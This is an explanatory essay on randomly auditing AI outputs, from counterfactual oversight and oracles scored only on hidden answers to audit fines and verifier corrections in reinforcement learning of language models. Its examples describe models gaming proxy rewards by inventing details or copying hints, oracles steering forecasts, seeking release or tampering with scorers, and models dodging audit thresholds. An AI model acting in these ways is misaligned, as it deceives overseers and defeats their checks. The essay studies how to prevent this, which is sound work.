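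On offensiveness ratings, the error for the oldest group fell slightly, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, while the average error over all groups rose from 3.9 to 6.0. Some loss elsewhere is not surprising, because the method was designed to help the hardest group. But it set its sampling rates proportional to the predicted squared error rather than its square root, which may have taken more checks from the other groups than necessary.

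Comparing several models raises a similar problem. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) found that some ways of choosing which outputs to check can make the estimate for each model more accurate and still increase the chance of picking the wrong model as the best. For a team without relevant past labels, it recommends grouping outputs by automatic score, sampling each group in proportion to its size, and combining the groups' averages. This is close to uniform sampling with the simple proxy in the earlier example, and the team doesn't have to learn check rates from a handful of labels.

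Researchers often want to test for a difference instead of estimating an average. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 language models and tested 2,361 hypotheses. With 100 human labels alone, about 10% of tests found an effect that didn't exist. Adding model labels without correction raised this to 30–40%.

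Corrections such as confidence-driven inference brought false positives down to the intended level, but they also raised the tests' miss rate, the share of real effects not detected, by up to 60 percentage points. A correction can remove the bias in a large set of model labels, but if those labels are poor, most of the information still has to come from the human checks.

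## Proposals to train AI on a few randomly evaluated answers

A company that has paid experts to check a sample of outputs can also train the model on the results. The checks then affect what the model does next, so incentives matter again. Two early proposals considered AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Paul Christiano proposed training on a few randomly evaluated decisions, and Stuart Armstrong proposed scoring only answers that nobody reads.

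### Acting now and asking a person later

Some machines, such as trading programs, make decisions too quickly for a person to approve each one. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano suggests that the machine toss a biased coin before each decision, one that lands heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If the coin lands heads, the machine asks a person what it should do. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if asked.

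At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions a day consults a person ten times a day. The person can answer long after the machine has acted, so they can spend hours on a choice the machine made in a second. Every decision has the same chance of being selected, so by the proof for independent selection, the best predictions are the same as if a person judged every case, and no weights are needed.

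In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this with the usual practice of labelling examples, training a model on them and then using it. The examples may go out of date, or contain patterns that don't hold later. A customer-service model trained on last year's questions has seen none about a product launched this month. If most of last year's complaints were in capital letters, the model may also have learned to overlook complaints in lower case.

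Drawing the sample from the cases the system handles in use deals with both problems, because new products and lower-case complaints enter the sample in proportion to how often they occur. The draw happens after the system has acted, so if the system can't predict which cases will be drawn, the checked cases can't differ systematically from the others. Good average behaviour on the checked cases therefore means good average behaviour on all of them.

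Good average performance does not rule out rare disasters. If one decision in a million is disastrous, the system above causes one disaster a day, and a person reviews one of those disasters about every 270 years, after the harm has happened.

The method requires a lot of the learner. It has to keep learning while in use, and Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, warns that the learner might behave very badly while adjusting to a change. It also has to predict a person's judgement from very few direct answers. In Christiano's example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weaker system needs more checks, although many copies can share the results. The learner must also have no motive to exclude the person, since a capable system would have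 many opportunities to do so.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A person can evaluate a decision without seeing the machine's prediction of their answer. A published forecast is harder to isolate from the outcome, because people react to it. Suppose an AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, in which many customers withdraw their money at once. The chance of a run is 0.05 if customers read no forecast or one below 50%. If they read a forecast of at least 50%, some panic and the chance rises to 0.6.

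If the developer scores forecasts that people have read, reports of 0.05 and 0.6 are both accurate. Each is a fixed point, a forecast that equals the probability of the event once people have read it. A system that ignores its own influence can settle on either. If its forecasts start above 0.5, runs occur in 60% of cases, so it adjusts its forecasts to 0.6 and stays there.

A system that takes its influence into account does best by reporting 0.05, but only because a quiet bank is easier to predict than one with a 60% chance of a run. If customers were more nervous and the forecast made a run 99% likely, the system would gain by causing the run, since a report of 0.99 would earn a Brier reward of 0.990, compared with 0.953 for a report of 0.05.

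When a forecast affects the outcome, the report with the highest expected score may be inaccurate. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues give a formula for how a forecast changes the probability of a bank run. The formula has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where the probability of a run matches the forecast. Under the Brier reward, forecasts of 10% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.91. A forecast of 100% makes the run 94.6% likely and has an expected score of 0.946, higher than any other report.

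Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a report that isn't a fixed point. For yes-or-no events, a specially designed rule can keep the best report close to a fixed point if the developer knows a limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the penalty for a given error then varies enormously from one probability to another. With three or more outcomes, no rule can make the remaining error arbitrarily small.

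### Scoring only the hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. They make the worst-case assumption that at least one possible answer would persuade people to release the oracle, and that release would give it the highest possible reward.

In their design, the oracle gives an answer o about a quantity F, and a random event E decides whether to hide it. If E happens, nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores it. If E doesn't happen, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

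R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is

E[R] = P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E].

The answer can't change P(E). When E happens, nobody reads the answer, so it can't change F either. The usual argument for proper scores therefore applies, and the best answer is the expected value of F given that the answer stays hidden. For a yes-or-no event, that is the probability of the event when nobody has read the forecast.

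The table compares the two ways of scoring the bank forecast. The last row is for the more nervous customers.

| Report | Chance of a run once people read it | Average score if read answers count | Average score if only hidden answers count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.760 | 0.650 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.069 |

The last column gives the average score per hidden answer. A report of 0.99 would cause a run only when the answer earns no score, so the run no longer helps the oracle.

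In earlier examples, a forecaster paid only for checked cases reported the probability among those cases, which was a distortion. The design here is meant to elicit that probability. Weighting couldn't turn the answer into a forecast for the cases where people read it, because those cases have no chance of being scored.

Dai points out that the two proposals are the same idea in machine learning terms, because hiding an answer means selecting it for training. In both, the system's output must not influence how the correct answer is produced.

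### The price of hiding answers

The oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero, but when its forecasts were published, actual profits were 30% higher than it predicted.

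The size of this gap can be useful to know. Armstrong's *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (2019) describes a version without a reward function, which predicts the next observation assuming its answer will be hidden. Comparing this with a prediction made without that assumption shows how much the answer might change the outcome. However, the second prediction is the self-confirming kind that the design is meant to avoid.

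Sometimes the user needs to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a predicted chance of death above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without this care and a 20% chance with it. If the unit scores forecasts that doctors have read, the best-scoring report for these patients is exactly 70%, which denies them the care. An oracle scored only on hidden answers does best to report 90%, so these patients get the care when doctors read its forecast.

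But when the forecast is hidden, the unit can't act on it. With 1,000 such patients and 1% of forecasts hidden, about ten would miss the extra care and about seven more people would die.

Hidden answers can also require expensive experiments. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of a funder choosing which of a million research projects to fund. The funder promises that, if the answer is hidden, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. With a million candidates, the two teams would almost never include the one the oracle had named.

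According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best suggestions were to have the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In one of Dai's entries, the oracle predicts the best posts that would appear on a research forum. If the answer is hidden, the researchers write their posts as usual and a program measures how similar the prediction is to them. Otherwise, they can read the predicted posts without waiting.

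Learning from hidden answers is slow. An oracle that answers one question a day about events a year ahead, with 1% of its answers hidden, receives three or four scores a year, each a year after the forecast. A developer could train it on historical data first and use the hidden answers only for corrections. But Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the oracle's forecasts had no influence on historical events, so it is unclear how it would behave once its forecasts influenced events.

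Hudson proposes an alternative that doesn't require hiding anything. Two forecasters predict the result of each possible action, and each earns its own score minus the other's. Choosing a more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by steering the decision. The decision maker can then always take the best action, without the random choices that decision markets need. The main proofs assume both forecasters know the true probabilities. In simple simulations, this reward made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

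### Several oracles at once

Hiding one oracle's answer doesn't help much if people can read another's. Suppose two companies forecast the bank run, each company independently hides 1% of its answers, and customers panic if they read either forecast of a run. If the second oracle predicts a run, the chance of a run when the first oracle's answer is hidden is

0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.59.

The first oracle therefore does best by reporting 0.59, which also predicts a run. The same is true of the second oracle, so both can stay at 0.59 even though the chance of a run would be 0.05 without any forecasts. Rubi and Johannes describe the same problem with two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. Using one random draw to decide whether to hide both answers would solve the problem in this example, but the companies would have to cooperate.

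A single company can create the problem by asking again. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to want all the answers and ask again in different words.

Forecasts with overlapping periods can form a longer chain. An oracle may predict what people will write next month, and those people may by then be reading another oracle's prediction for the month after. A hostile AI system that arises years later could then influence what people read today. Armstrong awarded $150 for finding this flaw.

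In the discussion under the *Contest* announcement, participants suggested that people stop using oracles for 30 days after a hidden 30-day forecast, with insurance to compensate the clients. At one question a day, with 1% of forecasts hidden, the oracles would be idle nearly a quarter of the time. The pause would break the chain, but a hostile system that arose during those 30 days could still influence the forecast.

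### Caring about later questions

The design also assumes the oracle maximizes only its score on the present question. Suppose publishing a false forecast of 0.6 for the bank would make later questions easier, raising the oracle's score on each by 0.01. The false forecast lowers its present score by 0.30, so an oracle that maximized its total score would gain from it after about 31 later questions. Scoring fewer answers wouldn't prevent this, because it reduces the loss and the gain by the same proportion.

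Researchers disagree about whether training would produce such a system. Dai argued in the discussion below the essay that training on the present question's error should remove any tendency to sacrifice accuracy now for better scores later. Christiano added that most common algorithms are known to optimise each question separately, at least roughly. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that systems with longer-term aims might still emerge if those aims were simpler to learn. Methods that keep whichever models do best over many questions would reward such aims directly. Rubi and Johannes thought that ordinary training may well produce oracles that optimise only for the present question, but they knew of no way to guarantee or test for this.

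In the same discussion, Alex Turner objected that the automatic scorer is a physical system, which a capable oracle might tamper with. Dai thought the risk would be much smaller if the scorer only compared a stored answer with an independently produced correct one, but later accepted that the oracle might try to change the correct answer instead.

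## Random audits during reinforcement learning of language models

The oracle proposals give unscored answers no reward, but developers of language models usually have a proxy that can score every answer. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a reward, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network trained on examples to predict which answers people prefer.

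Training a language model on a proxy reward also reinforces the proxy's mistakes. If a reward model gives higher scores to confident detail and can't check facts, inventing detail increases the language model's reward. A developer can limit this by auditing some answers with a more reliable but more expensive source of rewards, such as an expert, a stronger model or a longer series of software tests. How much the audits help depends on how their results are used to calculate the reward.

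### Replacing the proxy or correcting it

Let P be an answer's proxy reward and T its true reward, and let A be 1 if the developer audits the answer, which happens with probability π. The simplest design uses the true reward for audited answers and the proxy for the rest:

R = (1 − A) × P + A × T.

The average reward is (1 − π) × P + π × T, so at an audit rate of 5% the model still trains on a reward that is 95% proxy. The alternative keeps the proxy for every answer and adds a weighted correction to the audited ones:

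R = P + (A/π) × (T − P).

Because A/π averages 1, the average reward is T. This is the same augmented weighting, applied to training rewards instead of an estimate. The table compares the two designs at an audit rate of 5%, for a careful answer and a showy one that the proxy overrates.

| | Careful answer | Showy answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Average reward if audits replace the proxy | 1.0 | 1.435 |
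| Average reward if audits correct the proxy | 1.0 | 0.2 |

With replacement, the developer must audit more than 38% of answers before the careful answer is ahead of the showy one. The weighted correction puts the careful answer ahead at any audit rate above zero.

Random audits add (1/π − 1) × (T − P)² to the variance of an answer's reward, and at a 5% audit rate the first factor is 19. The showy answer receives 1.5 without an audit and −24.5 with one, so its reward has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 5.7. The careful answer adds no noise, because its proxy score P equals T. The noise from audits averages out over many answers, but each parameter update uses only one batch.

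Some training methods, including the popular Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), undo the weighting. GRPO takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average reward of all answers to the same prompt, and divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If a group contains eight equally showy answers and the developer audits one, that answer ends up with a score of −2.65 and the others with 0.38 each. These scores would be the same if the correction were ten times smaller, so dividing it by the audit probability π has no effect. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation avoids this problem.

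### Frequent small fines or rare large ones

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested audits on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, very small by current standards. They used the average score from two larger reward models as the true reward. Without audits, 41% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in true reward. The trained model also invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in response to 97% of test questions, up from 83% before reinforcement learning.

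Their audits replace the proxy with the true reward and add a fine:

R = T − F × max(0, P − T − τ).

The fine applies when the proxy overrates an answer by more than a tolerance τ. Before training, the proxy overrated about a tenth of answers by more than τ. Wang and colleagues kept the fine per point of excess (F) times the audit rate (π) at 1, so the fine was 50 per point at an audit rate of 2%, 20 at 5% and 5 at 20%.

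These fines are inverse-probability weights in all but name, since F equals 1/π. For an answer above the tolerance, the average reward works out at

T + τ − π × (P − T),

which is close to the true reward plus a constant. Comparing the three rates is therefore largely a test of how the noise from weighting affects training. The showy answer shows how the noise grows, if the tolerance is 0.5.

| Audit rate | Fine per point | Reward after an audit | Average reward | Standard deviation |
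|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | −39.8 | 0.67 | 5.8 |
| 5% | 20 | −15.8 | 0.64 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 5 | −3.8 | 0.44 | 2.1 |

All three averages are below the careful answer's 1.0. In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, fines with the same expected value deter equally well, however rare they are. A test of this in language models used two judge models to compare each trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers from before reinforcement learning.

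| Training | Share of answers audited | Win rate | Share of proxy gain without true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 0.666 | 41% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0.680 | 37% |
| Fine of 50 | 2% | 0.672 | 20% |
| Fine of 20 | 5% | 0.709 | 21% |
| Fine of 5 | 20% | 0.714 | 11% |
| True reward for every answer | 100% | 0.757 | −26% |

Across the three fines, the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 0.016 to 0.065). Rare severe fines halved the share of unsupported gain, but the answers were hardly better than without audits. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, and by 5% the model got about half the benefit of using the true reward for everything. Going from 5% to 20% took four times as many audits and added only 0.005 to the win rate. The exact shape of this curve is uncertain because each rate had three training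 runs and the runs at 5% differed considerably.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the effect to extreme training signals. The signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven answers to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. The lowest signal was −1.3 without audits, −7.5 at an audit rate of 20% and −28.7 at 2%. Each training step used 512 answers, so if a tenth of them exceed the tolerance, a 2% audit rate produces about one fined answer per step and a 20% rate about ten. When only one answer is fined, the update presumably also discourages the topic or wording that answer happened to have.

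More frequent audits also replace the proxy reward with the true reward more often, which could explain some of the improvement. At a 5% rate, audits without fines raised the win rate by only 0.014, so Wang and colleagues conclude that deterrence matters more. But they ran this control only at 5%, and replacement may contribute more at 20%.

Two common remedies that need no audits gave lower win rates than using no remedy. The win rate fell to 0.604 with a penalty for long answers and to 0.614 when the lower of two proxy rewards was used.

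### Random and targeted audits

A developer can also audit suspicious answers instead of random ones. In another condition, a second reward model from a different model family scored every answer, and an answer was audited if the first reward model's score exceeded the second's by more than a fixed threshold. That threshold would have selected 5% of answers before reinforcement learning.

The win rate was 0.731 with targeted audits, against 0.709 for random audits at 5% with the same fine. The interval for the difference runs from −0.010 to 0.053, so the advantage may be due to chance. The two reward models disagreed more as the language model changed, so the targeted rule ended up selecting 8.2% of answers, more than planned. Per thousand audits, the win rate rose by 0.0028 with random audits and 0.0026 with targeted ones. A practical advantage of random audits is that their number is predictable.

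A model can also learn to stay just below a fixed audit threshold, as the weather forecasters in the earlier example could by capping their forecasts at 19.9 mm. Wang and colleagues looked for this with a method economists use to find taxpayers who report incomes just below a tax threshold. In a narrow window below the audit threshold, they found 3.7% more answers than a smooth curve predicted (interval 0.1% to 7.5%). With random audits, the excess in the same window was 0.1%. The interval for the difference between the two is −0.2% to 7.6%, so the evidence is weak. The overall audit rate also went up, so any avoidance was small in scale.

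Under the targeted rule, answers below the threshold are never audited, so weights would help only if the developer also audited some of them at random. Answers just below the threshold would then have no advantage on average.

### Errors that an automatic check accepts

Developers often train models on mathematics and programming using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier compares an answer with a known solution or runs code against tests. The verifier is a proxy for correctness, because code can pass the tests and fail on other inputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens during training when the verifier accepts wrong answers.

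The verifier gives the errors it accepts the same reward as correct answers. In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate parameter for each. If the accepted error is already more common than the correct answer, training increases the ratio between their frequencies.

A monitor that uses only the training record, meaning all the prompts, answers, rewards and parameter updates, cannot reliably detect whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers. Suppose two possible worlds have the same verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. If training starts from the same model and uses the same random draws, it produces identical records in both worlds. The monitor has to give the same verdict in both, so it either raises a false alarm in the first or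 misses the errors in the second.

Reducing the errors without detecting them has the same problem. Suppose that the correct answers in one world are the accepted errors in the other, and vice versa. Any adjustment to training that makes errors rarer in one world then makes correct answers rarer in the other. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers.

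The theorem covers guarantees that must hold no matter which accepted answers are wrong. A monitor that uses information about the task, such as what good code looks like, can rule out many possible sets of wrong answers and may well succeed.

### Pushing the model away from audited errors

Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the probability of accepted errors fastest, and then move the parameters the opposite way. Each error found by an audit counts 1/π times, where π is the probability of an audit, so the estimate is correct on average even though only a random subset is audited. An accepted error has a proxy reward P of 1 and a true reward T of 0, so subtracting the estimate once from the ordinary update is equivalent to training on P + (A/π) × (T − P), where A is 1 if the output was audited and 0 otherwise.

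Correct answers and errors can have a lot in common, and pushing the model away from errors may also make correct answers less likely. Projected audit correction is meant to prevent this. If h is the estimated direction for errors and g is the direction that raises the verifier's acceptance rate fastest, the method moves the parameters against

h − (g·h / g·g) × g,

which is at right angles to g. For small steps, this correction doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so whatever probability the correction takes from errors must go to correct answers. The argument assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. To reduce errors overall, the correction must also be stronger than the pressure towards errors from ordinary training.

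Moya and colleagues tried the method on a toy task with Qwen2-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the verifier accepted wrong answers copied from the hint. Training lasted 20 rounds of 16 answers each.

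| Training | Share of accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Ordinary (GRPO) | 0% | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | 100% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | 50% | 99.1% | 93.9% |
| Projected correction | 25% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection | 100% | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Correction without projection | 50% | 99.1% | 97.2% |
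| Correction without projection | 25% | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The model learned to copy the hint under ordinary training. Both corrections prevented this. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. Projection helped mainly at the start. Under full auditing, 85% of answers were correct after five rounds with projection and 66% without it, but the final results were about equally good.

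Sparse audits suited this task well because errors made up 39% of answers at the start and were mostly of one kind. If only one answer in a thousand were an accepted error, auditing a quarter of the 16 answers in each round would find one about every 250 rounds.

The experiment also avoided the extreme signals that came with rare fines. Moya and colleagues scaled each correction to the size of the ordinary update, or to a fixed minimum if that update was very small. When every answer has the same audit rate, this scaling cancels the factor 1/π, so rarer audits make the correction's direction less reliable without making the correction larger. This may be one reason a quarter of the audits worked almost as well as all of them.

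### When the auditor is also learning

In these experiments, a program carried out the audits as planned. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two language models in training, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides which ones to challenge.

In their basic model, the solver gains Ω from a bad answer, such as a plausible guess in place of an admission of uncertainty, and loses D if an audit exposes it. Good answers are worthwhile if

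π × D > Ω,

the same kind of condition as for effort in peer grading. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the auditor has to check more than 25% of answers.

The auditor also responds to incentives. Suppose it receives a reward of 10 for each bad answer it catches and loses 0.5 for every audit. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than 5% of answers are bad. If the share falls below 5%, the auditor gains by stopping, and the solver benefits from bad answers again. The two incentives balance when 5% of answers are bad and the auditor checks 25%. Doubling the solver's penalty would halve the audit rate but still leave 5% of answers bad. To lower that share, the developer has to change the auditor's rewards. For example, raising the reward per catch to 20 would lower it to 2.5%.

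Training doesn't generally settle at this balance, so Agarwal and colleagues use a controller that changes both models' rewards during training. They tested it on programming problems with a solver and an auditor, each with 7 billion parameters. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test that it predicted the program would fail. A set of existing tests determined whether the program was correct.

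With one fixed set of rewards, the auditor was leaving 99.7% of programs unchallenged shortly after the midpoint of training, much as the model predicts. The controller reduced the share of problems with a wrong program from 62% to 29%, while training with fixed rewards left it at about 60%. Each method was run only once. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining more often, and on a separate benchmark it solved fewer problems in total than a solver trained with a fixed reward for correct programs.

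### Drawing the audit after the answer

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a scheme, which they haven't tested, for tasks without automatic tests. The auditor flags answers it classifies as wrong, and a more expensive judge reviews all of them. The judge also reviews each unflagged answer with a fixed probability. Errors can therefore be found even if the auditor never flags anything, and the auditor can lose reward for each one that a random review exposes.

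The random draw has to come after the answer and the flag are final, and neither model may know the result in advance. A solver that could predict which answers would be reviewed might take care only with those. If the judge reviewed 10% of answers, and the solver got all of those right but only half of the rest, its accuracy would be 55%. The judge would still find no errors, and weighting can't correct for errors that never appear in the sample.

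Suppose the auditor flags 100 of 1,000 answers, 70 of them wrong, and misses 45 wrong answers among the other 900. If the judge reviews every flagged answer and a random tenth of the rest, it reviews about 190 in total. An estimate of the overall error rate must then weight each reviewed answer by the inverse of its probability of review, which gives a weight of 1 to flagged answers and 10 to unflagged ones.

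Screening also increases deterrence. A wrong answer in this example has a 65% chance of reaching the judge, compared with 19% if the developer spread the same number of reviews evenly. The higher figure depends on the auditor continuing to flag wrong answers. Random reviews alone guarantee only a 10% chance, which may not deter the solver unless the penalty is large.

### Rewards for honest confidence

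The rewards so far concern only whether the answer is good. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state its confidence q as well. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

Y − (q − Y)².

In the earlier section on decision markets, this payment led experts to recommend the best project and forecast its outcome honestly. Here it gives the model an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right and to state its confidence honestly.

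Some proper scores don't encourage the model to choose the answer most likely to be right. If the penalty were the logarithmic score, an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, would earn 0, so the model could gain by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove that a bounded proper score avoids this if the reward for correctness is large enough.

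*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) adds a second confidence score, the model's confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls with the squared difference between the two scores when the answer is correct, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

The table covers only Qwen2.5-7B in both studies. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, after grouping answers by confidence.

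| Training data and reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, other kinds | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| General knowledge, Brier-type reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, correctness only | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 |
| Mathematics, Brier-type reward | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 |
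| Mathematics, with reasoning confidence | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 |

The Brier-type reward made stated confidence much more reliable, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, though the gap of about 0.2 on those questions is still large. The reward lowered accuracy by about one point for general knowledge and two for mathematics. But when Lee and Lee trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, accuracy on mathematics was 52.1% with the reward and 59.5% without it. Adding reasoning confidence raised the 52.1% to 56.7%.

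The extra terms in Lee and Lee's reward make it improper, however. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the model can choose the two confidences freely, its best stated confidence is

p / (1 + p(1 − p)),

or 48% for an answer with a 60% chance of being right. Models trained in this way tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so a push towards lower numbers may improve their measured calibration even though it rewards understatement.

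Both studies compared every training answer with a known correct one, so neither used sparse or weighted checks. As with other proper scores, random audits at a constant rate would leave the best report unchanged, but auditing confident answers more often would require weights to keep it unchanged. Without weights, and with an audit probability equal to the stated confidence q, a model that is right 60% of the time does best by stating 80%, and a model that is right at least 75% of the time does best by stating 100%.

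A developer could also use a judge model's estimate f of the chance that the answer is right, and correct it with audits:

2qf − q² + (A/π) × 2q(Y − f).

The average reward is the same as if the developer checked every answer, but the correction grows with the model's stated confidence. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a 90% chance of being right and the audit rate is 5%. An audit then lowers the reward by 32.4 if the model stated 90% confidence, and by 3.6 if it stated 10%. Training on such rewards could have the same problems as rare large fines.

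### People as the source of true rewards

The true rewards in these experiments came from larger reward models, the rule of a toy task, software tests and answer keys, and no person judged an answer during training. These sources are practical to use often. In the experiment with fines, a 5% audit rate meant about 15,000 audits per run and a 20% rate about 61,000, far more than the few hundred human checks in most studies of model outputs.

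Human reviewers also make mistakes, which reduce deterrence. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, deterrence depends on the expected loss from auditing a bad answer minus the expected loss from auditing a good one. If reviewers reject 80% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, this difference is 60% of the full penalty. The minimum audit rate in the earlier example then rises from 25% to 42%.

Weighting makes the average reward equal to the reviewers' verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. If reviewers tend to accept wrong answers because they sound authoritative, training will favour such answers even if the reviewers audit everything.
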